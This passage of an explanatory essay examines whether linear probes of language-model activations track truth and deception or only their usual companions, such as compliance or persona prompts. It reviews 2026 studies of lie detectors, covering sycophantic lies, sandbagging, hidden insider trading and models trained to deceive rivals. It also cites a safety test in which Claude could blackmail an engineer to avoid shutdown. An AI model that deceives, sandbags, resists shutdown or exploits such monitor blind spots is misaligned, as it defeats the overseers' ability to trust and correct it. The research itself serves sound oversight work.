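For any of these tools, the reading has to follow its target even when the target's usual companions are missing or reversed. Suppose a developer wants a probe for truth, and the model's activations contain two signals. Truth is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. Compliance is +1 if the statement does what the user asked and −1 if it doesn't. The probe adds them with two weights:

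score = w₁ × truth + w₂ × compliance

A positive score means "true". In the training examples, users always ask for true answers, so the true statements comply and the false ones don't. One probe has weights of 0.7 for truth and 0.3 for compliance, and another has these weights the other way round. They give the same scores until a user asks for a lie:

| Truth | Compliance | Mostly truth (0.7, 0.3) | Mostly compliance (0.3, 0.7) |
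|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| −1 | +1 | −0.4 | +0.4 |

When truth and compliance disagree, the probe that relies mostly on truth is always right and the other is always wrong. Developers normally test a probe on examples held out from training, but this can't distinguish the two probes because truth and compliance agree in those examples too. More examples of the same kind wouldn't help, just as counting more skunks and raccoons wouldn't show what causes their stripes.

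A test that includes a few disagreements can still hide the problem. Suppose truth and compliance disagree on 5% of the true statements and 5% of the false ones. The probe that relies mostly on compliance is 95% accurate. Researchers often report a probe's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random true statement above a random false one. This probe's AUROC is 0.9975 overall but 0 among the disagreements, so researchers need to report those cases separately.

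A probe can end up relying on compliance even if the activations also contain a perfect signal for truth. Many training procedures favour small weights, which makes the probe rely more on whichever signal changes the activations more. If truth and compliance lie along perpendicular directions, and compliance moves the activations about 1.5 times as far, the probe will rely about 30% on truth and 70% on compliance.

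In this example, the developer can fix the probe by also training it on statements for which the truth and compliance signals disagree. To give every true statement a score of +1 and every false one −1, the weights must satisfy w₁ + w₂ = 1 where the signals agree and w₁ − w₂ = 1 where they disagree. The only solution is a weight of 1 for truth and 0 for compliance. But the developer first has to think of compliance as something the probe might rely on. If the true statements in the training data were also the ones that most people believe, the probe could still rely on popularity.

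Acting on a probe's reading can also make two probes disagree where they previously agreed. A false statement that doesn't comply scores −1 on both probes. Making it comply raises its score to +0.4 on the probe that relies mostly on compliance, although the statement is still false. A model trained to score higher on that probe could therefore learn to comply more without becoming more truthful. Like painting stripes on a raccoon, this training would change the sign people read without changing what it used to indicate.

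### Targets that nobody can observe

Researchers can label whether a statement is true, but labeling whether a model represents it as true is much harder. The two labels usually agree on easy questions, so a probe trained on facts may detect what is true, what the model represents as true, or what people generally say. Cases where the model is mistaken would help separate these possibilities, but researchers need independent evidence of what the model represents to identify such cases.

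Fraser-Taliente and colleagues faced this problem when they studied whether Claude suspects that it is being tested. In one safety test, Claude could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In some cases, Claude did not blackmail the engineer and voiced no suspicion, but the description of its activations included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me." Nobody can check that description against Claude's beliefs, so the researchers changed the inputs and tested whether the measured suspicion changed as expected.

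Descriptions showed signs of suspicion in 16% of cases in a test of destructive actions during coding, on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of real conversations. Making test scenarios more realistic lowered the measured suspicion. We would expect these results if the descriptions track Claude's suspicion. But suspicion and artificial-looking text occur together in these comparisons, so the descriptions might instead reflect how artificial the text looks, even if Claude draws no conclusion from it.

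Researchers could separate the two by training a model on documents stating that requests in one realistic format are always tests and that requests in one contrived format always come from real users. If the model has learned this rule and the descriptions track suspicion, the descriptions should mention suspicion more often for the realistic format.

In another investigation, the researchers did remove a likely companion. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one case it answered in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. The prompt mentioned vodka, which could have explained the choice of language, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The descriptions also helped them find faulty training data, in which someone had translated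 the prompts into English but not the replies.

### Whether human concepts are there to find

If a probe relies on the wrong signal, researchers can train a better one, provided the network also represents the right concept. The natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to expect that it does. It holds that the structure of the world leads capable learners to similar concepts, whatever their design. The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024) that if the hypothesis is broadly right, most human concepts have a faithful and fairly short translation into the terms of a capable AI.

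Wentworth thinks that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his pessimism about advanced AI, basically rejects this hypothesis. As Wentworth describes Yudkowsky's view, a capable AI's concepts are alien to people, at least where it matters. An attempt to read a human concept from the AI would then pick up a proxy, which would stop matching the human concept in new conditions. Interpretability would provide "weak correlative heuristics", and better methods would not make it reliable. Wentworth gives this view a probability of about 10% to 20%.

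The longer the translation, the more evidence researchers may need to find it. A yes-or-no label can at best rule out half of the remaining possibilities, so choosing between a million possible translations takes at least 20 well-chosen labels (2²⁰ is about a million). If a faithful translation takes a million bits to write down, researchers may need a million labels, many of them for unusual cases. A probe trained on fewer labels could fit them all and still be wrong elsewhere.

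The theorem that robust agents must learn a causal model only partly supports the natural abstraction hypothesis. The theorem takes the variables as given, but the dispute over the hypothesis is largely about whether a machine would divide the world into the same variables as people do.

Yudkowsky's reply to Wentworth was less absolute. He wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI, because concepts that help predict nature are likely to overlap with human ones. He expects less overlap in concepts about possible actions, and least in reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. For example, an AI with nothing like effort might have no concept of "easy to understand". He considers both human values and corrigibility (an AI's willingness to let people correct it) heavily reflective.

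If he is right, some readings should be much more reliable than others. Whether a statement about electrons is true depends on the world, but whether an answer is deceptive also depends on what the model represents as true and what it is trying to achieve. Whether an answer is harmful depends partly on human values. Success with a probe for factual truth would then be little evidence that a probe for deception works.

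Another commenter on Wentworth's essay argued that an AI that predicts people will need a concept of human values. Someone predicting which mistakes students will make on a maths problem does better if they know the right answer. Similarly, an AI could better predict what people say about their values if it clearly understood what they were trying to express. This argument applies well to language models, which learn by predicting what people write. To continue a story about a liar, a model has to keep track of what the liar knows and what the other characters believe.

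But as the commenter acknowledged, a model can represent human values without being guided by them. Similarly, a probe trained on stories about liars might find the model's concept of human deception but miss the model's own deception, which could involve a different part of its activations. For oversight, researchers therefore need examples in which the model itself deceives someone.

Yudkowsky suspected that he and Wentworth disagreed more about whether training can reliably aim an AI at a concept, even if the AI has that concept. Wentworth replied that he doesn't expect ordinary training to do this either. Their disagreement about concepts still matters for monitoring, because a developer can read a concept in a model without making it the model's goal.

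### New cases and unfamiliar concepts

Some readings may fail because people have not settled how a concept applies. In an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, compares the familiar uses of a concept to training data. Philosophers try to extend the concept to unfamiliar cases, for example by asking whether medical experiments on pigs are wrong. There may be no objectively correct way to extend it, but people may still care how an AI does so. The AI would then have to learn a particular human way of reflecting, even if people can't fully describe it.

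Carlsmith doesn't think an AI's concepts must match human ones exactly. An AI might have "schmonesty", a concept that overlaps heavily with honesty but differs in some cases, and still be honest wherever it matters. The most dangerous behaviour, such as killing people or escaping human control, is usually easy to classify. He also thinks a concept needs to withstand only as much pressure as an AI will put on it. An AI that merely avoids dishonesty is less likely to reach strange borderline cases than one that tries to be as honest as possible.

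By this standard, a proxy is acceptable for oversight if it matches its target wherever the monitor is used. A probe that confuses truth with compliance might work for an assistant that nobody asks to lie, but not for one that writes fiction or advertising. Manipulation is Carlsmith's hardest case. A very capable AI could influence people in ways they can't understand, so they could not label examples of manipulation, and mistakes could have lasting consequences.

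In her talk *Alignment and Interpretability* (Kim, 2023), the interpretability researcher Been Kim describes a different gap, between human concepts and machine concepts. She draws them as overlapping circles. Some human concepts may be missing from the machine, and some machine concepts may have no human equivalent. She compares the problem to explaining *jeong*, a Korean word for an attachment between liking and loving that grows over time, to someone unfamiliar with Korean culture. She argues that unexpected machine behaviour is likely to come from the concepts that only machines have. A monitor built from a list of human concepts could miss this behaviour.

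Kim also warns against assuming that machine concepts match human ones. Many researchers used to explain image classifiers by marking the pixels that seemed to affect an answer. In 2018, she and her colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, which made its answers meaningless, but the explanations looked virtually the same. A similar check would help with concept readings. If a probe detects deception just as well in an untrained network, its accuracy is not evidence that training produced a concept of deception.

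People can learn some machine concepts. Kim and her colleagues studied AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind that learned only by playing against itself. They looked for directions in its activations that were stronger along the lines of play it chose than along those it rejected. They kept a direction only if it helped teach another program to choose similar moves in new positions. This test ruled out 96% of the candidates. From the rest, they selected those that AlphaZero's games explained better than human games did.

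Chess grandmasters chose moves in positions that illustrated these concepts, saw what AlphaZero would have played, and then tried new positions. In one example, AlphaZero gave up its queen for two less valuable pieces to gain a lasting positional advantage. All the grandmasters chose more of AlphaZero's moves afterwards, some by a large margin. Kim describes no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. Chess also makes it easy to check whether an unfamiliar idea works, because the game has a winner, but there is no such check for an unfamiliar concept of harm.

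### Evidence that would favour each view

A probe can rely on compliance even when the activations represent truth, so a single failed probe does not favour Yudkowsky's view over Wentworth's. A better test would use several properties that usually accompany truth, such as compliance, popularity, confident wording and a trusted source. Researchers would train a probe on statements that separate truth from all but one of these properties, test it on statements that separate truth from the remaining one, and repeat this with each property held out in turn.

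If natural abstraction holds for truth, the probe should soon become accurate even for the companion left out of training, and this should hold across networks with different designs. If networks have only proxies, each new companion should reveal new errors, however many others the training covered. If Yudkowsky is right, errors should also be worse for reflective concepts such as deception than for facts about nature. His claim mainly concerns AIs far more capable than today's, so it matters whether these errors grow or shrink as models improve. Success with language models would be weaker evidence about an AI that learned mostly by trial and error, because language models learn from text in which people use human concepts.

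If Carlsmith's concern is right, errors should instead cluster in cases where careful people disagree about the right label. More labels from the same people would not remove those errors, because the labels would conflict. Kim's view would gain support if readings of human concepts failed to predict some of a model's decisions, while a direction found without human labels predicted them well. Researchers could then try to teach people the concept that direction represents and test whether they could predict the model's decisions in new cases.

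## Truth and lie probes when truth is separated from its usual companions

In 2026, several groups tested truth and lie probes on cases where truth is separated from the features that usually accompany it. Their method resembles Keil's story of the raccoon that doctors dyed to look like a skunk. The researchers keep the property they want to detect, reverse its usual signs, and check whether the probe tracks the property or the signs.

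Adding the word "not" is the smallest such change. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports on probes trained only on simple affirmative statements. In layers 4 to 10, these probes had an AUROC near 0 on negated statements, so they almost always ranked false ones above true ones. Probes trained the same way on the middle layers handled negated statements well. Someone who had tried only an early layer might have concluded that the model had no general concept of truth. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that the truth direction for medical questions mostly still worked when the style of language changed, but failed under negation and on questions from a different exam.

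### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, studied five kinds of truth, mainly in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B:

- definitional, such as a triangle having three sides
- empirical, such as the temperature at which water boils
- logical, such as 99 being less than 100
- fictional, such as Frodo carrying the One Ring to Mordor
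- ethical, such as whether it is wrong to tell a jury the correct information

Probes tested on the same kind of statement they were trained on had AUROCs above 0.95. They also worked well on the other kinds; for example, a probe trained on definitions scored 0.99 on empirical facts. Shared wording is unlikely to explain such transfer. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examined older truth probes trained on statements about cities. Those probes scored 0.96 and 0.99 on negated Spanish translations, while a classifier that saw only the words of the same statements scored 0.50.

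Ying and colleagues then built two sets of lies. For the first, they asked the model a multiple-choice science question, then asked again after a user claiming to be an expert had favoured one of the answers. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted this as a sycophantic lie. In the honest comparison, the user favoured the model's original answer and the model kept it. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe cannot find the lies by detecting agreement.

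For the second set, Ying and colleagues prompted the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. They labelled true statements in this set as lies, because the user expected false ones.

Probes trained on the five kinds of truth scored only about 0.55 on these two sets. On the second set, a score near 0 would have meant that they tracked factual truth, and a score near 1 that they tracked the user's expectation. They tracked neither consistently. A probe that gave truth and compliance equal weight would behave this way, because the two would cancel out whenever they disagreed. A probe trained on the second set scored about 0.28 on ordinary truths. Some reversal is expected from a probe that has learned to label true statements as lies.

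A probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each one as the best probe trained on a single dataset. Ying and colleagues conclude that general truth directions exist and that training on one dataset fails to find them. The result is good evidence that the model has some signal common to these cases, but it does not show that the combined probe would detect a kind of lie that was missing from its training data.

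It is also unclear what the combined probe detects. A true statement complies with a user's request for a fact, and a false one complies with a prompt that calls for dishonesty. The statements labelled honest in both datasets are therefore the ones that comply. A probe could fit both datasets by detecting compliance, although it would need another signal to detect sycophantic lies.

The difficulty probes have with sycophantic lies seems to come partly from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, probes for definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth scored 0.74 on these lies before this training and 0.62 after it, and even 0.74 is a poor score for a monitor.

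### Comparing the directions of two probes

A linear probe has one weight for each dimension of the activations, so its weights define a direction. The usual way to compare two directions is their cosine, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. In Ying and colleagues' experiments, the cosine between two probes explained 56% of the variation in how well a probe transferred from one dataset to another (R² = 0.56), while a weighted version, the Mahalanobis cosine, explained 98%.

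The weighted cosine gives more weight to dimensions along which the activations vary more. Suppose the activations vary independently along two axes, with variance 100 along the first and 1 along the second. One probe has weights of 1 and 3, and another has weights of 1 and −3. Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 9) ÷ 10 = −0.8, which makes them look almost opposite. Their weighted cosine is (100 − 9) ÷ (100 + 9) = 0.83, because the activations hardly vary along the axis where the probes disagree. The weighting matters in a real network like Llama, whose activations have 8,192 dimensions but effectively vary along fewer than 100. Many of the truth probes were nearly perpendicular by the ordinary cosine even though each worked on the other's data, so perpendicular probes are weak evidence that a network has separate concepts.

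The figure of 98% is less surprising than it looks. The weighted cosine is the same as the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data:

weighted cosine = covariance of the scores ÷ (standard deviation of the first probe's scores × standard deviation of the second's)

If the second probe learned from the test domain and is nearly perfect there, any probe whose scores agree with it will also do well. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *The Geometry of Lies*. In their role-play experiments, the weighted cosine again predicted transfer better than the plain one, though its R² was only 0.67, against 0.41 for the plain cosine. Developers can use the weighted cosine to help explain why a probe failed, but not to anticipate failure on an unfamiliar kind of lie, because calculating it requires a probe trained on labelled examples of that lie.

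Ying and colleagues also removed directions from the activations one after another. After removing those that worked for every kind of truth, they still found directions that worked for one kind but were close to chance on most others. They therefore think the model encodes truth along a spectrum of directions, from general to specific. If so, a probe trained on one dataset picks up a mixture of general and specific directions, and nothing in that dataset determines how much of the mixture is general.

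### Personas who deny facts

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, collected 8,916 answers from Llama 3.3 70B and two of Google's Gemma models. For each of 1,486 questions, each model answered once as a helpful assistant and once as one of 15 personas who deny the relevant fact. Some personas exist in real life, such as a flat-earther, and others come from fiction or history, such as a citizen of *Star Trek*'s Federation and a medieval physician. Asked whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged, the assistant said it was real and the conspiracy theorist said the government had faked it.

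A probe could separate the true answers from the false ones by detecting the persona's prompt, since only the false answers follow it. The researchers therefore also placed both answers after the same persona prompt, where a probe for truth should still tell them apart.

They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even if it fits the role. Ying and colleagues made the opposite choice for a model told to play a dishonest person. If that model says that Paris is the capital of France, the statement is honest by the first definition and a lie by the second. A developer who wants to protect users from false information needs the first definition, while one who wants to know whether a model is going against what its user expects needs the second. In these cases, a probe that is accurate by one definition will be wrong by the other.

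To find out what probes follow instead of truth, von Klinski and colleagues wrote three further tests. In each, one companion of truth always accompanies the false answer:

- Likelihood: in earlier rounds of a game, false answers earn points and the model mostly gives them, so a false answer becomes the more probable continuation.
- Persona belief: the prompt describes Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, but it leaves the model free to agree or disagree with her.
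- Compliance: the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks this rule and the false answer, "[11]", follows it.

The table gives the AUROC on Llama for eight earlier probes, a version of the first that the researchers adapted to conversations, and their new probe.

| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
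|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple true and false statements | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| The same statements in a conversation | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Stories in which a character may lie | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
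| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to one prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| "Yes" or "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| "Yes" or "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

### What the earlier probes followed

The compliance test was the hardest, and six of the nine earlier probes scored below 0.15 on it. They nearly always ranked the false answer in the right brackets above the true answer in the wrong ones. Likelihood alone does not explain this, because some of the same probes had perfect or nearly perfect scores on the likelihood test. They may respond to any kind of mistake, including the use of the wrong brackets. The one earlier probe that did well on compliance scored 0.00 on persona belief and 0.20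 with separate prompts, so it mostly ranked false answers above true ones in those two tests.

The probe based on "Did you lie?" fell from 0.90 to 0.33 when both answers followed the persona's prompt. It scored 0.99 when both answers followed the ordinary assistant prompt, so the drop came from the persona and not from inserting an answer the model would not have given.

On Llama, every earlier probe failed at least one of the three tests. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three, but only 0.17 when both answers followed the persona's prompt. Some still unidentified factor other than likelihood, belief and compliance must have caused the low score.

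The new probe learned from the same simple statements as the second probe in the table, plus questions with a prompt that requires the wrong answer. For example, the prompt tells the model to always answer "No", and the question is whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data include both answers and label "Yes" as honest. The example with two weights suggested this remedy of training on cases where the true answer violates the instruction. The added questions raised the score on the compliance test from 0.11 to 1.00, and a version without any new subject matter did just as well. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) applied the same idea to sycophancy. In 29% of its examples of non-sycophantic replies, the user was right and the model honestly agreed, so a probe that detects only agreement misclassifies them.

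The new probe passes the compliance and likelihood tests, but this is to be expected because its training had already separated both from truth. Its results on persona belief and on the personas themselves are more informative, since its training included neither. They are some evidence that separating truth from a few companions can help with others. But several earlier probes also passed the belief test, and the new probe has weak spots, the worst of which is fictional worlds. On Gemma 3, its AUROC for a wizard from the *Harry Potter* books was 0.69 with a shared prompt, perhaps because the model was trained on so much text in which magic is real.

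### When truth and the prescribed answer always agree

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) examined the extreme case, in which the training data contain no disagreement. In its game, the prompt gives a model a secret value, 0 or 1. The model should report this value to an ally and the opposite value to a rival. Most versions use a new code of two letters on every turn, to prevent a probe from simply reading which symbol the model is about to write.

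Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies. The true value and the prescribed answer are the same in every example, so a probe for one is also a probe for the other. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. With a rival the two are opposites, which means that the same probe's two scores must add up to 1:

AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

The table shows how well probes read the true value in conversations with rivals. Jayabahu trained some of the models by rewarding them for playing the game and only instructed others to play it.

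| Model | False answers to rivals | Probe trained on allies only | Probe trained on allies and rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, rewarded | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, rewarded | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, instructed | 94% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Mistral 7B, rewarded | 54% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The second probe recovered the true value perfectly from the same Gemma activations on which the first probe scored 0.006. A researcher who saw only the first score might think that Gemma had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it. In Mistral, which had learned to give rivals one fixed answer, the first probe followed the truth. So the training labels alone don't determine whether a probe will follow the truth.

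The second probe had about twice as many training examples, including labelled conversations with rivals, so Jayabahu can't say how much of its success came from separating the two labels. The prompt also states the secret value, so the probe may only be reading a copy of it. In another version, the model has to infer the value by comparing the lengths of two queues. In an instructed Gemma model, the second kind of probe could read a stated value by layer 4, but for the inferred value it was at chance through layer 16 and later reached 1.000. The delay suggests that the model had to work the value out first. But this model deceived rivals only some of the time, so the result does not fully reproduce the one in the table.

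Training a new probe for every condition can create a similar illusion. Jayabahu gave Llama 14 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals. He trained a separate probe on allies for each wording, and the probes' scores on rivals ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe trained on another wording scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14. For one wording, the new probe and the fixed one were both perfectly accurate on allies but scored 0.080 and 0.986, respectively, on rivals. The model's weights stayed the same, so much of the apparent change came from retraining the probe.

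### Better directions in the same activations

Outside such a game, researchers seldom know exactly which signals a probe might pick up instead of the one they want. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) looked for a way to leave out the misleading signals. They trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B playing characters with a reason to lie, then tested it on other kinds of deception, such as hiding insider trading in a report and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly at some tasks).

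They first reduced the activations to their top 100 principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the role-play activations vary most. They then added components to the probe one at a time, choosing whichever most improved its results on labelled examples of the new deception. They still set the probe's weights using role-play alone, and they tested it on examples of the new deception that they had not used to choose the components.

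| Probe | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play, all activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-play, 19 components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen with labelled examples | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the new kind of deception | 0.936 | 0.869 |

About fifteen well-chosen components were enough to nearly match a probe trained on the new deception. The activations contained the information, but the first probe had learned a direction that did not generalize. The components it relied on most predicted the new cases poorly.

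Developers won't have labelled examples of every kind of deception. Yoo and Skapars therefore had a language model read the passages that activated each component most and least, describe the contrast, and rate how likely it was to matter in other settings. Choosing components this way closed 78% of the gap between the first and third rows for insider trading, but only 25% for sandbagging.

The chosen components may still not represent deception. The language model described one of the best as a contrast between denying or deflecting and giving details, but honest people also deny things. Separating lies from denials requires keeping the wording the same. Al Zami and colleagues did this with a test in which a model says whether it knows the answer to a question. In Llama 3.3 70B, 78 of the replies "I do not know the answer" were lies, because the model had shown that it knew, and 112 were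 honest. A direction built from honest and deceptive role-play scored 0.912 on the whole dataset but 0.721 on these identical replies, no better than the best random directions. A direction built by comparing questions the model could answer with questions nobody could answer scored 0.793 on them. This direction may still respond to differences between the questions, and it failed a similar but much smaller test on Gemma 3.

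### When a failed readout suggests a missing concept

A probe can fail even when the model represents what the probe should detect. It may read the wrong layer, as with negated statements, or learn the wrong direction, as in Jayabahu's game. It may also rank cases correctly but have its threshold in the wrong place, which AUROC does not reveal. One of the probes that Al Zami and colleagues tested on denials of knowledge had an AUROC of 0.936, but it detected none of the 139 lies at a threshold that flags 1% of answers to ordinary requests. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports the same problem with a sycophancy probe. Under new forms of influence, the probe still ranked responses well, but at its original threshold it classified them no better than guessing.

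How well probes transfer also varies between models. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), probes for agreeing with a user's factual claims and probes for agreeing with a user's opinions worked nearly as well on each other's cases in Gemma 3 12B. In Llama 3.1 8B, their AUROC fell by 0.22 to 0.30 on each other's cases. This could mean that Llama has two separate concepts of sycophancy, but the same drop would occur if it had a single concept and each probe had detected a different feature that usually accompanies it.

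To argue that a concept is missing from a model, researchers would need to show that probes fail at every layer, even when trained on varied examples that separate the concept from the properties likely to accompany it. They would also need to show that the same method finds other concepts in the same model, and to try nonlinear probes. The model's behaviour is also evidence, because a model that gives the right answer until a user disagrees must have had some way of producing that answer, even if no probe can find it afterwards. None of the failures described here meets this standard, and in several cases a better probe found the signal.

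### Whether the model uses what a probe reads

A probe can succeed on a signal that the model doesn't use. To test whether Llama 3.1 8B uses the directions they had found, Ying and colleagues pushed its activations along them as it answered 1,024 factual questions. On average, directions specific to one domain raised the ratio of the right answer's probability to a wrong answer's by about 5%, while the general direction lowered it by about 7%. They suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect the model's answers. But the effects are small, and the test favoured the specific directions because many of them came from factual datasets, while the general one also mixed in sycophancy.

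Jayabahu found a wider gap between how well a direction reads the truth and how well it controls the answers. In the rewarded Gemma model, one direction read the secret value perfectly, but pushing along it made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. In an instructed Gemma model, the direction that read the truth less well had more effect on the answers. A larger push did have an effect in Qwen, but Jayabahu notes that it may only have favoured one of the two answers. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) also found that the directions that detect deception can differ from those that control it.

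Switching off parts of a model gives better evidence of use. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) studied attention heads, the components that move information between words, in twelve models. It ranked each model's heads by how differently they respond to true and false statements, and again by how differently they respond to users with right and wrong opinions. In a typical model, about two thirds of the top heads were the same in both rankings. Switching off the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B raised its rate of agreeing with mistaken users from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging facts only went from 69% to 70%.

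Pandey argues that the poor transfer of probes to sycophancy does not prove that sycophancy has a separate mechanism. Pandey's explanation is that probes trained on sycophancy and on false statements point in different directions because each also learns details of its own dataset. Simpler directions, calculated as the difference between two averages, transferred with an AUROC of 0.83 in the same Gemma model. This supports the view that a probe can fail to transfer even when the two tasks share a signal. Pandey also concludes that the model detects the user's error and agrees anyway. But the shared direction also makes words like "none" more likely and words like "yes" less likely, so it may represent a tendency to disagree, which usually accompanies falsehood in these prompts. Agreement about opinions lies along a different direction, which is evidence against the shared direction representing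 disagreement of every kind. Switching off the shared heads had no clear effect in the largest models, which Pandey attributes to other components performing the same function.

Even if a model uses its truth signal, the signal need not depend on knowledge of causes. The model could reject "painting stripes on a raccoon makes it a skunk" because its training data described Keil's study or because a painted raccoon still has most of a raccoon's features.

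A truth probe could still help test for causal structure. Researchers could reuse both versions of the story about tovens, the invented beetles, and use the probe to measure whether the model represents a toven with an altered shell as still being a toven. If the result changed when only the direction of causation changed, the activations would contain a judgement that depends on the causes, even if this didn't show in the model's written answer.
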